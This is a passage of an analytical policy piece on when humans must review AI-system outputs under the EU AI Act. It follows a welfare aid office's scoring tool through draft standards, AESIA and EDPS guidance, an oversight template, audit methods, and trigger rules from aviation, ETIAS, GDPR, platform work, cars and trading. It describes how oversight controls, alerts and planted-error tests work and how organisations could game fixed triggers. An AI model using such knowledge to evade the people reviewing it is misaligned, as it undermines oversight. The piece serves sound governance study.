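A technical standard could save buyers from negotiating a review rule with every provider. The European standards committees have a draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, where "prEN" marks a proposed European standard. The German standards institute, DIN, sells the text from 105.20 euros, and only the table of contents is free.

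### A draft that sorts oversight by time

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight measures: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. They differ in when a person acts. In the aid office, a caseworker could do retrospective review by reading a sample of last week's files every Friday. An alert could hold back a letter when an applicant's declared income doesn't match their tax record. Under continuous monitoring, a caseworker might watch the scores as they come in.

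Triggers fit naturally in the alert category, because an alert needs an event to set it off. The heading doesn't specify who defines that event, how large a discrepancy must be to trigger an alert, or whether a provider has to use alerts.

Before these categories, the draft covers risk management, with headings that run from identifying risk scenarios to "reaction timeframe" to selecting and documenting measures. If the order reflects the method, a provider would first ask what could go wrong, then how long a person has to stop it, and then choose a measure. A caseworker can stop a wrong refusal of aid until the letter is sent, so holding letters overnight would give the caseworker several hours. An exam system that removes a student on the spot leaves almost no time to intervene. A separate clause covers "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", which would fit Baum and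 Laux's example of the car that brakes by itself.

Another clause is called "overload and conflict". A caseworker who needs ten minutes per file can read 48 in an eight-hour day. If alerts hold back 200 letters that day, somebody has to decide whether the other 152 wait, go out unread or move to a colleague. Article 14 does not mention workload, so a standard that made providers plan for this would fill a gap.

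The draft also has a section on deployer measures, with headings on the conditions for using them, limits to the remaining risk and notifications. This section could narrow the dispute between Gardhouse and colleagues and Wojdyło, at least for providers, by limiting how much providers may leave to the deployer. For remote biometric identification, where the Act already specifies when review is required, the heading "Technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" suggests a lock in the software.

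The draft could still change. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and set 7 October 2026 as the last day for comments, which the committee still has to work through. At this stage, another draft in the series of AI Act standards, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments and missed the required level of approval both by number of countries and by population, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Human oversight still shared a draft with logging and transparency in February 2026 and got its own document only afterwards. Even a text that passes its vote needs the Commission's approval before it gives a presumption of conformity.

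The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a parallel project, ISO/IEC DIS 42105. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it under the title "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems", with a German comment period ending on 16 February 2026. The international ballot closed three days later, according to ETUC. If the document contains only guidance, as the title suggests, the JRC's objection that recommendations alone cannot support a presumption of conformity applies to it. A provider could still cite it to justify its own solution.

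The European Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. They can help the aid office find out whether Article 14 applies to its scoring tool, but they do not cover when a caseworker should open a file.

### The Spanish recommendation to validate everything

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), gives a much more direct answer in its guide to Article 14. It wrote the guide as part of the country's pilot sandbox, where companies try out the Act's requirements with authorities and experts. The guide, last revised on 10 December 2025, is not legally binding, and AESIA intends to update it for the Digital Omnibus.

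AESIA distinguishes three levels of human involvement. "Human in command", which applies to every system, means that people hold ultimate responsibility and take the critical decisions. The other two are the usual "in the loop" and "on the loop", except that AESIA's human on the loop acts only after an action has taken effect. AESIA concedes that the volume of actions often makes it impossible to keep a person in the loop, but says that high-risk uses usually require a person to validate each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". It advises against on-the-loop oversight in these uses because the damage to fundamental rights may be hard to reverse.

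One of the two running examples in AESIA's guidance is a system for granting aid to families, much like the one in the aid office. The system proposes an amount, and a public official checks each proposal against the family's economic and social information and sets the final amount. AESIA gives two reasons for reviewing every application. The decision does not have to be immediate, because the system only makes proposals, and the decision matters a great deal to the family.

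The other example is a smart insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, the doctor validates or adjusts it using the patient's blood values, and the patient then fills the pump with that amount and administers it. This design is cautious, but many automated pumps work differently. A pump that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 adjustments a day, so a doctor with 50 such patients would have to review 14,400 a day, many of them at night. AESIA's recommendation is therefore workable only because the pump in its example is slow. For a fast pump, it would amount to a ban or would have to be replaced by something else, such as alarms.

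A recommendation to validate everything formally sets a trigger, because every output is due for review as soon as it arrives. Nobody has to define an anomaly or choose a threshold. For the aid office, this is far clearer than Article 14, and it matches the position of the first lawyer, who wanted a caseworker to see every file.

But it makes the difficulty harder to see by moving it elsewhere. Suppose the office has one caseworker with 160 working hours a month. If she has to validate 10,000 files in that time, she has just under 58 seconds for each. She will read some properly and approve the rest with little or no review, and the guide contains no rule on which files should get the ten minutes. An office that can afford ten or eleven caseworkers avoids this problem, but one that bought the system to employ fewer of them will have it and can still report full compliance with the recommendation.

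AESIA's levels also omit a useful middle option that Baum and Laux's scheme allows, which is to hold the letters overnight. A caseworker could pull the doubtful ones before the rest went out in the morning, without validating every file. AESIA's objection about irreversible damage would then apply only to the wrong refusals she did not pull, and their number would depend on how well the office chose which files to show her.

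AESIA asks for more record-keeping than the Act expressly requires. The system should log both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took. This log would let the aid office count how often caseworkers changed a score. The office could not tell whether a caseworker had checked an unchanged score or approved it without reading, unless the log also recorded whether she opened the file and for how long.

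### Planting errors on purpose

In the guide, AESIA also suggests that providers test whether reviewers notice mistakes by building in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the correct dose. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to do the same.

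AESIA wants this mode used only in test environments, before release and during training, because a planted error in live operation could become a real one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, however, recommends "awareness checkpoints" during live work to keep people alert when real failures are rare. This 2025 TechDispatch paper comes from the technology and privacy unit of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. It gives the example of airport-style X-ray screening, where software inserts fictional threat items into the images at unpredictable intervals while staff are working. The screeners find out at once whether they caught or missed the item.

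The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A screener who misses a fictional knife lets nothing dangerous through. If the aid office altered a real family's score and the caseworker missed it, the family could lose its aid. The office could avoid this by planting fictional applicants and having the system delete their letters before sending. Reading these cases would take up the caseworker's time, but she would be tested under ordinary working conditions, without knowing it. AESIA's version is safer and easier to run, though people who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than usual.

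### Alerts and samples in the EDPS paper

The EDPS paper TechDispatch is useful because it treats uncertainty about when to intervene as a cause of failure in its own right. According to the paper, many organisations deploy automated systems without clear protocols on when human intervention is necessary, so staff do not know whether they are expected, or even allowed, to challenge an output. The paper does not state an EDPS policy position or offer a legal interpretation.

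Its example comes from Poland, where public employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers were allowed to override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines on when or how to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Under Article 14(4)(d), these advisers would count as enabled to override the system, as long as the override function worked. A written trigger would not have reduced their workload, but it would have made it harder for managers to tell them not to change the category.

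The paper also describes an automated system for welfare eligibility, which should identify cases that do not fit its predefined criteria, alert a human and, where necessary, transfer control. Its two examples are a conflict between income records and declared income, and hardship without documents to prove it. The first would be a workable trigger in the aid office once somebody had decided how large the conflict must be. The second is much harder to automate, because a system that reads documents cannot easily detect hardship that appears in none of them. The office would probably need a box on the form where applicants can describe it.

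The office also cannot assume that the system will hand over difficult cases by itself. The EDPS paper warns that a system may carry on even when it detects high uncertainty, if nobody has built in a mechanism for passing the case to a person.

For high volumes, the paper departs from AESIA altogether. It describes real-time review of every decision as often impractical in fields such as welfare distribution, and presents sampling as the alternative, with people reviewing a representative subset of outputs. It lists three weaknesses of sampling: the review comes after the decision has taken effect, errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, and an error affecting only a small group may not show up at all. To limit these problems, it proposes making samples represent different groups and raising the sampling rate for high-risk or low-confidence cases.

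It gives no rates, but suppose 500 of the aid office's 10,000 monthly files have conflicting income records. If caseworkers read 20 percent of those and 2 percent of the other 9,500, they read 100 + 190 = 290 files, which takes about 48 hours. That is less than a third of one person's working month, whereas reading every file would take 1,670 hours. But 400 of the 500 files with conflicting records would still go through unread, even though the office knows about the conflicts.

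Two official bodies have considered nearly the same case and reached different answers, AESIA mainly because of the harm and the EDPS because of the volume. The EDPS paper is more realistic about staff time, while AESIA takes irreversible harm more seriously. The sampling proposal itself states that review comes too late for the people affected, which supports AESIA's concern. Neither document gives the aid office a reason to treat grants and refusals alike. A wrong grant costs the office money, but a wrong refusal can leave a family without a home. Reading every refusal before the letter goes out and sampling the grants would satisfy most of both concerns.

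### A form for writing the rule down

The office has to record whatever it decides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a form for this, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Baum and Laux co-wrote the paper, so its approach is not independent of theirs.

Users of the template first describe the task, the AI system, the people and the organisation, and then the oversight itself. Gaube and colleagues split oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch and correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, people look at results in aggregate, for example to check whether accuracy is falling, and change the system or the way staff use it. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations.

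The process part of the template is the one that concerns timing. For every layer, the organisation fills in four steps:

1. Monitor: which signals the overseers receive, how they interpret them, and how often they look (continuously, on a schedule, or when some other event occurs).
2. Assess risk: how the overseers judge what the signals mean for safety or rights.
3. Decide: which decision protocol applies, "predefined rules or human judgment", and how the overseers document their reasons.
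4. Intervene: what kinds of intervention are available, and whether they happen in real time, on a schedule or under certain conditions.

An organisation that fills in step 1 and writes a predefined rule in step 3 has set a trigger. But step 3 also accepts "human judgment" as an answer, as in one of the worked examples from Gaube and colleagues, a hiring system that scores recorded interviews from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor audio makes the system's transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. The hiring manager has a warning tool that tracks the transcription error rate and the audio quality. However, the entry under decision protocols instructs all overseers to decide based on their training, their duties and "their own discretion", so a manager who sees a transcript with 20 percent of its words wrong has no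 rule for whether that is too many.

The insulin example in the same paper is more definite, and it shows how to oversee a fast pump without asking a doctor to approve every dose. The pump adjusts the background insulin by itself, often while the patient sleeps. The patient is the main real-time overseer, and alarms that grow louder warn her of predicted high or low blood sugar. She can accept a recommended dose, override it, change the target, check her blood with a finger prick, or switch the automation off. Clinicians review the data every quarter and after a reported safety incident. The doctor in AESIA's example would find this arrangement alarming, and the template still sets no blood sugar value at which the patient must act.

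Filled in for the aid office, the process part might look as follows. The figures and staff roles are invented.

| Step | Real-time layer: caseworkers | Systemic layer: senior caseworker and technician | Compliance layer: legal officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | A score that would refuse aid; declared income more than 10 percent away from the tax record; a self-employed applicant | Wrong scores in a random sample of 200 files; the monthly share of refusals | Complaints; reports from the other layers; letters that went out without a required review |
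| Interpretation | Compare the score with the documents in the file | Compare the sample with the 10 errors that 95 percent accuracy implies | Compare the reports with the Act and with aid law |
| Frequency | Every working day, before the letters go out | Monthly, and after every software update | Quarterly, and immediately after a serious incident |
| Risk assessment | What a wrong decision would do to this family | Whether the errors recur or concentrate in one group | Whether further use could endanger fundamental rights |
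| Decision protocol | Any one signal makes a review due, and the letter waits | At 16 or more wrong scores, the technician investigates | With reason to consider that there is a risk, inform the provider and the authority and suspend use |
| Documentation | The score, the caseworker's decision, her reason and the time spent | The sampled files, the errors and the conclusion | Written reasons, including reasons for not suspending |
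| Intervention | Override the score | Change the settings, or send more types of file to the caseworkers | Stop the scoring; order a second look at past refusals |

If 2,000 of the 10,000 scores are refusals and another 300 files show one of the other two signals, caseworkers review 2,300 files before the letters go out. With the sample of 200, the total is at most 2,500 files, or about 417 hours a month. That would occupy two to three people and take a quarter of the time AESIA's approach would. However, most wrong grants go through unread, and the office learns about them only through the sample.

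The table also contains rules that an outsider can dispute. An advocate for self-employed applicants might ask why the income limit is 10 percent when their income varies so much from year to year. A technician might say that 16 errors is too many to wait for. An entry that read only "discretion" would have given them nothing specific to dispute. The template does not help with choosing the numbers, though, and Gaube and colleagues say that thorough answers need people with expertise in the task, the technology and AI governance. A small aid office may have expertise only in the task.

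### Checking that oversight works

An auditor needs a way to tell whether an oversight arrangement meets Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, describes two approaches at opposite ends of a range.

The first is a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has learned about her tendency to trust outputs too much, whether she has been trained on the system's limitations, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can check these items quickly, but Langer, Lazar and Baum object that doing so does not show that oversight reduces any risk. No list could be complete either, since one can always add another item, such as a maximum length for an oversight shift. They also find it unclear how often anyone should repeat the check.

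Their alternative is an empirical test. Overseers monitor the system for a set period, and testers record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and replace bad decisions with better ones. Testers could also compare several designs of the oversight process. The test measures what Article 14 is supposed to achieve, but it takes time and expertise in experiments with people, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. An organisation might also have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

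AESIA's forced error mode could supply the material for such a test, but a precise result would take months of a caseworker's time. Suppose she gets 400 test files, 20 of them with planted errors to match the system's error rate of 5 percent. At ten minutes a file, the test takes 67 hours. If she catches 15 of the 20 errors, her detection rate is 75 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 89 percent. With 4,000 files, 200 errors and the same detection rate, the interval would shrink to about 69 to 80 percent, but the test would take 667 hours, or over four months of her working time. The testers could save time by planting errors in a larger share of the files, but a caseworker who finds a mistake in every third file will soon be looking for them more than she does in her ordinary work.

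Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for instance by starting with the checklist and adding a test where the results are not clear enough. For timing, there is also an option in between that takes less work than a test. If the office has written down its triggers and its system logs every review, an auditor can compare the two. For example, if every refusal must be reviewed and a month has 2,000 refusals but only 1,940 logged reviews of refusals, 60 letters went out in breach of the office's own rule. Unlike a list of training courses, this comparison shows whether caseworkers looked when they were supposed to, though not whether they read carefully.

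An office with no written rule has nothing to compare the log with. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any implementation could pass as compliant, and an organisation can always defend its approach afterwards as the best possible one. An office that left everything to the caseworker's discretion could present either 1,940 reviews or 40 as the result of sound professional judgement.

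### What a contract can settle before December 2027

Until the high-risk duties apply to its system on 2 December 2027, the aid office cannot rely on Article 14 against its provider, and there is no finished European standard to cite. The office can still put the review rule into the purchase contract. AESIA already expects deployers to identify the requirements the system must support and to check them in acceptance tests before taking delivery.

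The office could require the provider to deliver a system that holds back every refusal until a caseworker has decided, lets the office change the income limit without buying a new version, records every review, and includes a forced error mode. It could also require notice before every software update, so that it knows when to draw a fresh sample. If the acceptance test shows that the system can send a refusal that no one at the office has read, the office can refuse delivery.

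For the two parties, a contract could even settle the question on which Gardhouse and colleagues and Wojdyło disagree. If the office promises to carry out the provider's oversight measures, it has to do so whatever Article 26 turns out to mean. The provider can also use the contract later to show that it arranged for oversight.

The families are not parties to this contract, so an applicant whose refusal nobody read before it went out usually cannot sue if the office breaks the review clause. The office and the software provider can also agree to drop the clause when it becomes inconvenient. The office can reduce that risk by insisting that the provider copy the review rule into the instructions for use. From December 2027, Article 26(1) would then oblige the office to follow the rule, and a market surveillance authority could ask to see the log.

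## Rules elsewhere that state when a person must step in

The aid office's families would be safer if a law, rather than a contract between the office and its supplier, required someone to read each refusal. Rules of this type already exist for air passengers, travel permits, app-based work, self-driving cars and share trading. Each requires a person to act when a certain event occurs, and several also state what happens if nobody acts. In Article 14 of the AI Act, only the two-person check on biometric identification does the same.

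### Every match

When someone books a flight, the airline stores a passenger name record with details such as the itinerary, payment method and baggage. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016) requires airlines to send these records to a national office, the Passenger Information Unit. Before the flight arrives or departs, software at the unit compares the records with pre-set criteria and with databases, such as those of wanted persons. Under Article 6(5), a person must individually review every positive match by "non-automated means" to check whether the police or another authority needs to act. The unit may pass a match to them only after this review. The directive sets no limit in hours for the review, but it is of little use if it ends after the passenger has left the airport.

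The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), upheld the directive on a narrow reading. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had found the software wrong about at least five of every six people it flagged. The Court accepted this error rate because a person reviews each match before it has consequences, but concluded that the system's suitability therefore depends essentially on how well this review works.

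The Court also specified what the check must involve. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for judging whether a flagged passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime and whether the software discriminates. The unit must keep records of the reviews and drop any match that does not support a reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), almost three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board was still urging national legislators to amend their laws.

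Many AI systems would have difficulty meeting one part of the ruling. Because the directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, the Court ruled out self-learning software that changes its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to find out why such a program had flagged a passenger, which could make the individual review pointless. The same problem would arise in the aid office if a rule sent the caseworker every refusal but the system could not show her what had lowered the score. She would have to assess the application from scratch, which takes longer, or trust the score.

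A rule that covers only matches also leaves out everyone the software clears. The Court mentioned the possibility of such "false negatives" but did not think they made the system unsuitable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) uses the same trigger for ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who do not need a visa. The software checks each application for "hits", such as a passport reported stolen, an earlier overstay, a watchlist entry or a match with specific risk indicators. If there are none, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. If there is a hit, staff at a central unit have 12 hours to check whether the data correspond to the applicant. If the hit is false, they delete it and the system issues the authorisation. If the data do correspond, or doubts about identity remain, a national unit must decide.

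When a risk indicator produces a hit, the national unit must always assess the risk individually and may never refuse automatically. For some other hits, staff only verify a fact and have no discretion. For example, they must refuse if a passport really is on the EU's list of stolen documents. A human decision can therefore mean quite different things within the same law.

Under the EU regulation, if another country's data caused the hit, that country has 60 hours to send an opinion, and a missing reply counts as a positive one. The same applies to Europol, the EU's police agency. The national unit must normally decide within 96 hours of the application, so it would still have 24 hours left after 12 hours for the first check and 60 for the opinion. It gets more time if it asks for documents or an interview. The regulation doesn't treat a missing decision by the unit as approval, so an applicant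 whose file is still unread after 96 hours doesn't automatically receive an authorisation.

These rules are mostly not yet in use. In January 2025 most of the regulation did not yet apply, and the Commission had not yet set the starting date, according to Immigrazione.it (2025), an Italian site on immigration law.

### Every adverse decision, or a request

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, makes the decision the trigger. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that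 a human intervene and contest the decision. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and up to two more in complex cases.

The aid office therefore does not have to wait for December 2027. A refusal of aid has legal effects, so if refusal letters go out without a caseworker's involvement, the office needs a national law that permits this. The safeguards in that law then determine what the caseworker must do.

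Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

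SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and makes the decision. But if an aid office's caseworkers sign every refusal the system proposes and follow its score in practically every case, an applicant could still argue that the score is the decision.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had examined the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated automatic deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions too. After these rulings, an organisation that claims human involvement should expect to prove it, for instance by showing who looked at a case, what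 they knew and whether they spoke to the person affected.

The European Union then adopted a more specific rule for this kind of work in the Platform Work Directive of 2024. Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The worker's explicit consent does not exempt the platform from this duty, although it can under the GDPR. The platform must also give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

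For other decisions that the software takes or supports, such as refusing to pay for a job, the directive requires human review only at the worker's request. The platform must reply with a precise explanation within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks of the decision. For example, if a courier loses a payment on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but the deadline for correcting the mistake is 15 March. After that, the courier can only point out that the platform is late, or ask for compensation if a correction is no longer possible.

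Article 10 also protects the reviewers, as an early draft of the AI Act would have done. They need the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding it. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years, and change or abandon a system if necessary when they find infringements or a high risk of discrimination. Two years is a long time for a platform that changes its software every month. When a state screens passengers on selected flights within the EU, the European Data Protection Board recommends reassessing the selection every six months, with an automated reminder.

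Data protection authorities can fine platforms for breaking these rules, up to the GDPR's higher limit of 20 million euros or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is more. But national parliaments must first turn the directive into law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Days earlier, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

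### Limits in cars and on trading floors

Rules on automated driving require the car to detect when a person must take over. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on certain roads. The manufacturer defines the conditions in which the system can drive, such as road type, speed and weather. When the car is about to leave these conditions, it must issue a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. For a foreseeable event such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, the demand must come as soon as the car detects the event.

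The warning becomes more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre normally starts no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, but it may start at once after a severe failure. In ten seconds, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130.

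EU technical standards on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, require an investment firm that trades by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of times a strategy may repeat itself. When a strategy reaches its repeat limit, the system switches off automatically and stays off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. The trader in charge and an independent risk control function watch the trading in real time, with alerts that must appear within five seconds of the event. They must respond in a timely manner, but the regulation sets no specific time limit. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

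Regulators wanted to prevent losses like the one in 2012, when faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Even so, the standards let each firm choose the size of its limits. They require only that the limits be numerical and set out what must happen when an algorithm reaches one.

### Impact levels and classes of action

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about each system before using it. The answers determine which of four levels the system is on, from level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to level IV, for decisions with very high and irreversible effects. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, while the software may decide alone at levels I and II.

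This is easy to apply because a department settles the question once, not 10,000 times a month. But it treats all of a system's decisions alike. If the aid office were a Canadian federal department and its system were rated level III, caseworkers would have to decide all 10,000 files, including the 8,000 grants. That is five times as many decisions as if they handled only the 2,000 refusals. At level II, they would not have to decide any.

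In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is guidance, not law. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an AI agent needs human approval, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. It also recommends requiring approval when the agent behaves unusually.

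A checkpoint on payments partly answers Gardhouse and colleagues' worry about events that nobody listed in advance, because the software only has to detect that the next step is a payment, whatever led to it. The checkpoint helps less with harm from a series of small steps that each look harmless.

| Rule | Event | Who acts | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNR Directive | A positive match | Staff of the Passenger Information Unit | Before any transfer; no number of hours | The match goes no further |
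| ETIAS regulation | A hit | Central unit, then national unit | 12 hours for the first check, 96 for the decision | A consulted country's silence counts as a positive opinion; no default for the national unit |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects; under some exceptions, a request | The organisation's staff | One month to answer a request, extendable | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
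| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | A decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | A human being at the platform | Before the decision | The platform may not restrict or close the account |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | A worker's request for review | The platform | Two weeks | The decision stands, and the platform risks a penalty |
| UN Regulation 157 | The car leaves its design conditions, or a fault occurs | The driver | Normally at least ten seconds | The car slows down and stops |
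| Algorithmic trading standards | An algorithm reaches a limit or trades unexpectedly | Trader and risk control staff | Alert within five seconds, then a timely response | A system that has reached its repetition limit stays off |
| Canadian directive | A system at level III or IV | A federal official | Before the final decision | The department may not issue a decision |
| Singapore's framework | A high-stakes, irreversible or unusual action | Someone the organisation appoints | Before the action | The agent waits if the organisation has built in the checkpoint; no legal penalty |

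### What carries over to benefits and hiring

Regulators could write these triggers because the tasks were narrow, such as keeping a car in its lane or sending trading orders. They also knew the harm they wanted to prevent, whether a crash, a wrongful arrest or a ruinous trading loss. And software can detect the triggering event by counting orders or registering a match.

None of these rules requires anyone to know beforehand that the machine is wrong. Passenger Information Units review every match because a sixth of the matches are correct and the units can't tell which ones without looking. People often discover the anomalies mentioned in Article 14 only when they open the file, whereas the system records a refusal as soon as it happens.

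A rule for refusals would therefore carry over to benefits fairly easily, because the task is narrow and the harm of a wrong refusal is well known. Reviewing 2,000 refusals a month at ten minutes each would occupy about two caseworkers. Sending every self-employed applicant's file to a caseworker would follow the same logic as the car's transition demand. The office could also copy the repetition limit from the trading standards. It sends about 95 refusals on a working day, so if the system produced 150 in one day, the office could hold the letters until a senior caseworker released them.

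The default is harder to copy, because the office has no equivalent of stopping at the roadside. Holding back a refusal protects a family from a wrong decision but leaves them without money or an answer while the rent falls due. The office could treat silence as ETIAS does, so that a refusal nobody confirms within ten working days becomes a grant. If caseworkers missed 100 of the 2,000 refusals and the average grant were 300 euros, this would cost 30,000 euros a month, some of it for families who were entitled to the money anyway. The cost would fall on the office, which can hire another caseworker, rather than on the families.

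Hiring is harder because most applicants are rejected. Suppose 300 people apply for one job, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top ten. The other 290 are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover, and after the SCHUFA ruling an employer would find it hard to argue that the tool only made a suggestion. Reading the other 290 applications for five minutes each would take about 24 hours. An employer might accept this for one post, but it probably bought the tool to avoid such work, and 50 posts like this a month would require more than seven full-time readers.

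A rule for hiring would probably need a different trigger. It could require a person to read every application that the tool excludes on a single criterion, such as a gap in the CV, plus a random sample of the rest. A default in the applicant's favour when nobody confirms a rejection in time is possible only at the early stages, because an employer can offer an interview on that basis but will not offer a job.

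### Gaming and box-ticking

Critics of fixed triggers object that organisations will work around them. If the law requires a caseworker to read every refusal, the aid office can set its system to grant one euro to applicants it would otherwise refuse. If the rule covers scores below 50, the provider can adjust the scale until most unwanted applicants score 51. A department that fills in the questionnaire about its own system has an interest in a level II result. An office can also comply on paper by having one caseworker sign all 2,000 refusals without reading them.

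The one-euro grant is mostly a drafting problem. The Platform Work Directive covers decisions "of equivalent detriment" along with suspensions, and an aid law could likewise cover any award below what the applicant asked for. The SCHUFA ruling shows that courts can also look past an organisation's label for a decision. This brings back some of the vagueness that the trigger was meant to remove, but only in borderline cases, because the rule still clearly covers an ordinary refusal.

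Applicants can game a trigger too. If they learn that caseworkers check every income more than 10 percent away from the tax record, some will declare an income 9 percent too low. The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in the PNR case. It held that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work, but that authorities do not have to reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. If a passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine everything, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. The aid office could similarly publish that it compares incomes with tax records but keep the 10 percent limit secret. Checking a random sample of the remaining files would catch some of those who guess the limit.

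The objection about box-ticking is stronger, since a law can require someone to open a file without ensuring that they think about it. Records help to some extent in detecting this. Under the ETIAS regulation, the file must show which member of staff assessed the risk, when, with which data and why they decided as they did. An auditor who finds the same sentence used to justify 400 refusals has good evidence that nobody was really deciding, though box-ticking would be much harder to detect if the caseworker varied the wording. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that a court would take evidence of repeated wording seriously.

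An open norm does not prevent any of this, and it gives an auditor no rule to check the office against. To get around a trigger, the office has to do something visible, such as moving the cut-off or granting one euro, which a journalist or an applicant's lawyer can then question.

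## Signals that can prompt a human review

A rule that sends every refusal to a caseworker needs only the system's output. But it leaves the aid office's 8,000 monthly grants unreviewed, and it doesn't suit an employer who rejects most applicants. To choose which of the remaining cases to review, an organisation needs signals, meaning information that makes one case, or the whole system, look more doubtful than usual.

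Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies intervening. This can fail if a cue is unavailable, undetected or misinterpreted. In the aid office, a conflict between declared income and the tax record is available only if the system fetches the record before the letter goes out. The caseworker detects it only if her screen shows it clearly. To interpret it correctly, she has to consider how much self-employed incomes vary.

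### Probability and entropy

The most convenient signal is the probability that many models attach to their outputs. A neural network that sorts cases into categories usually computes a raw score z for each category, then uses the softmax formula, p(i) = e^z(i) / Σ e^z(j), to convert the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the top-class probability, and a low value suggests a doubtful case.

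Entropy, H = −Σ p × ln p, takes the probabilities of all categories into account. It is zero when one category has a probability of 1 and highest when all categories are equally likely.

Suppose the aid system chooses between full aid, reduced aid and refusal:

| | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
| Full aid | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reduced aid | 0.01 | 0.225 |
| Refusal | 0.49 | 0.225 |
| Top-class probability | 0.50 | 0.55 |
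| Entropy | 0.74 | 1.00 |

For file A, the entropy is 0.347 + 0.046 + 0.350 = 0.74. An office with time for only one file would open A if it went by top-class probability and B if it went by entropy. File A seems the better choice, because the family gets either everything or nothing and the two outcomes are almost equally likely. But neither measure accounts for what the outcomes mean to the family. With only two possible outcomes, the two measures always rank files in the same order.

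Both signals catch borderline files. They miss files in which the system is wrong but the numbers are lopsided.

### Whether 99 percent means 99 percent

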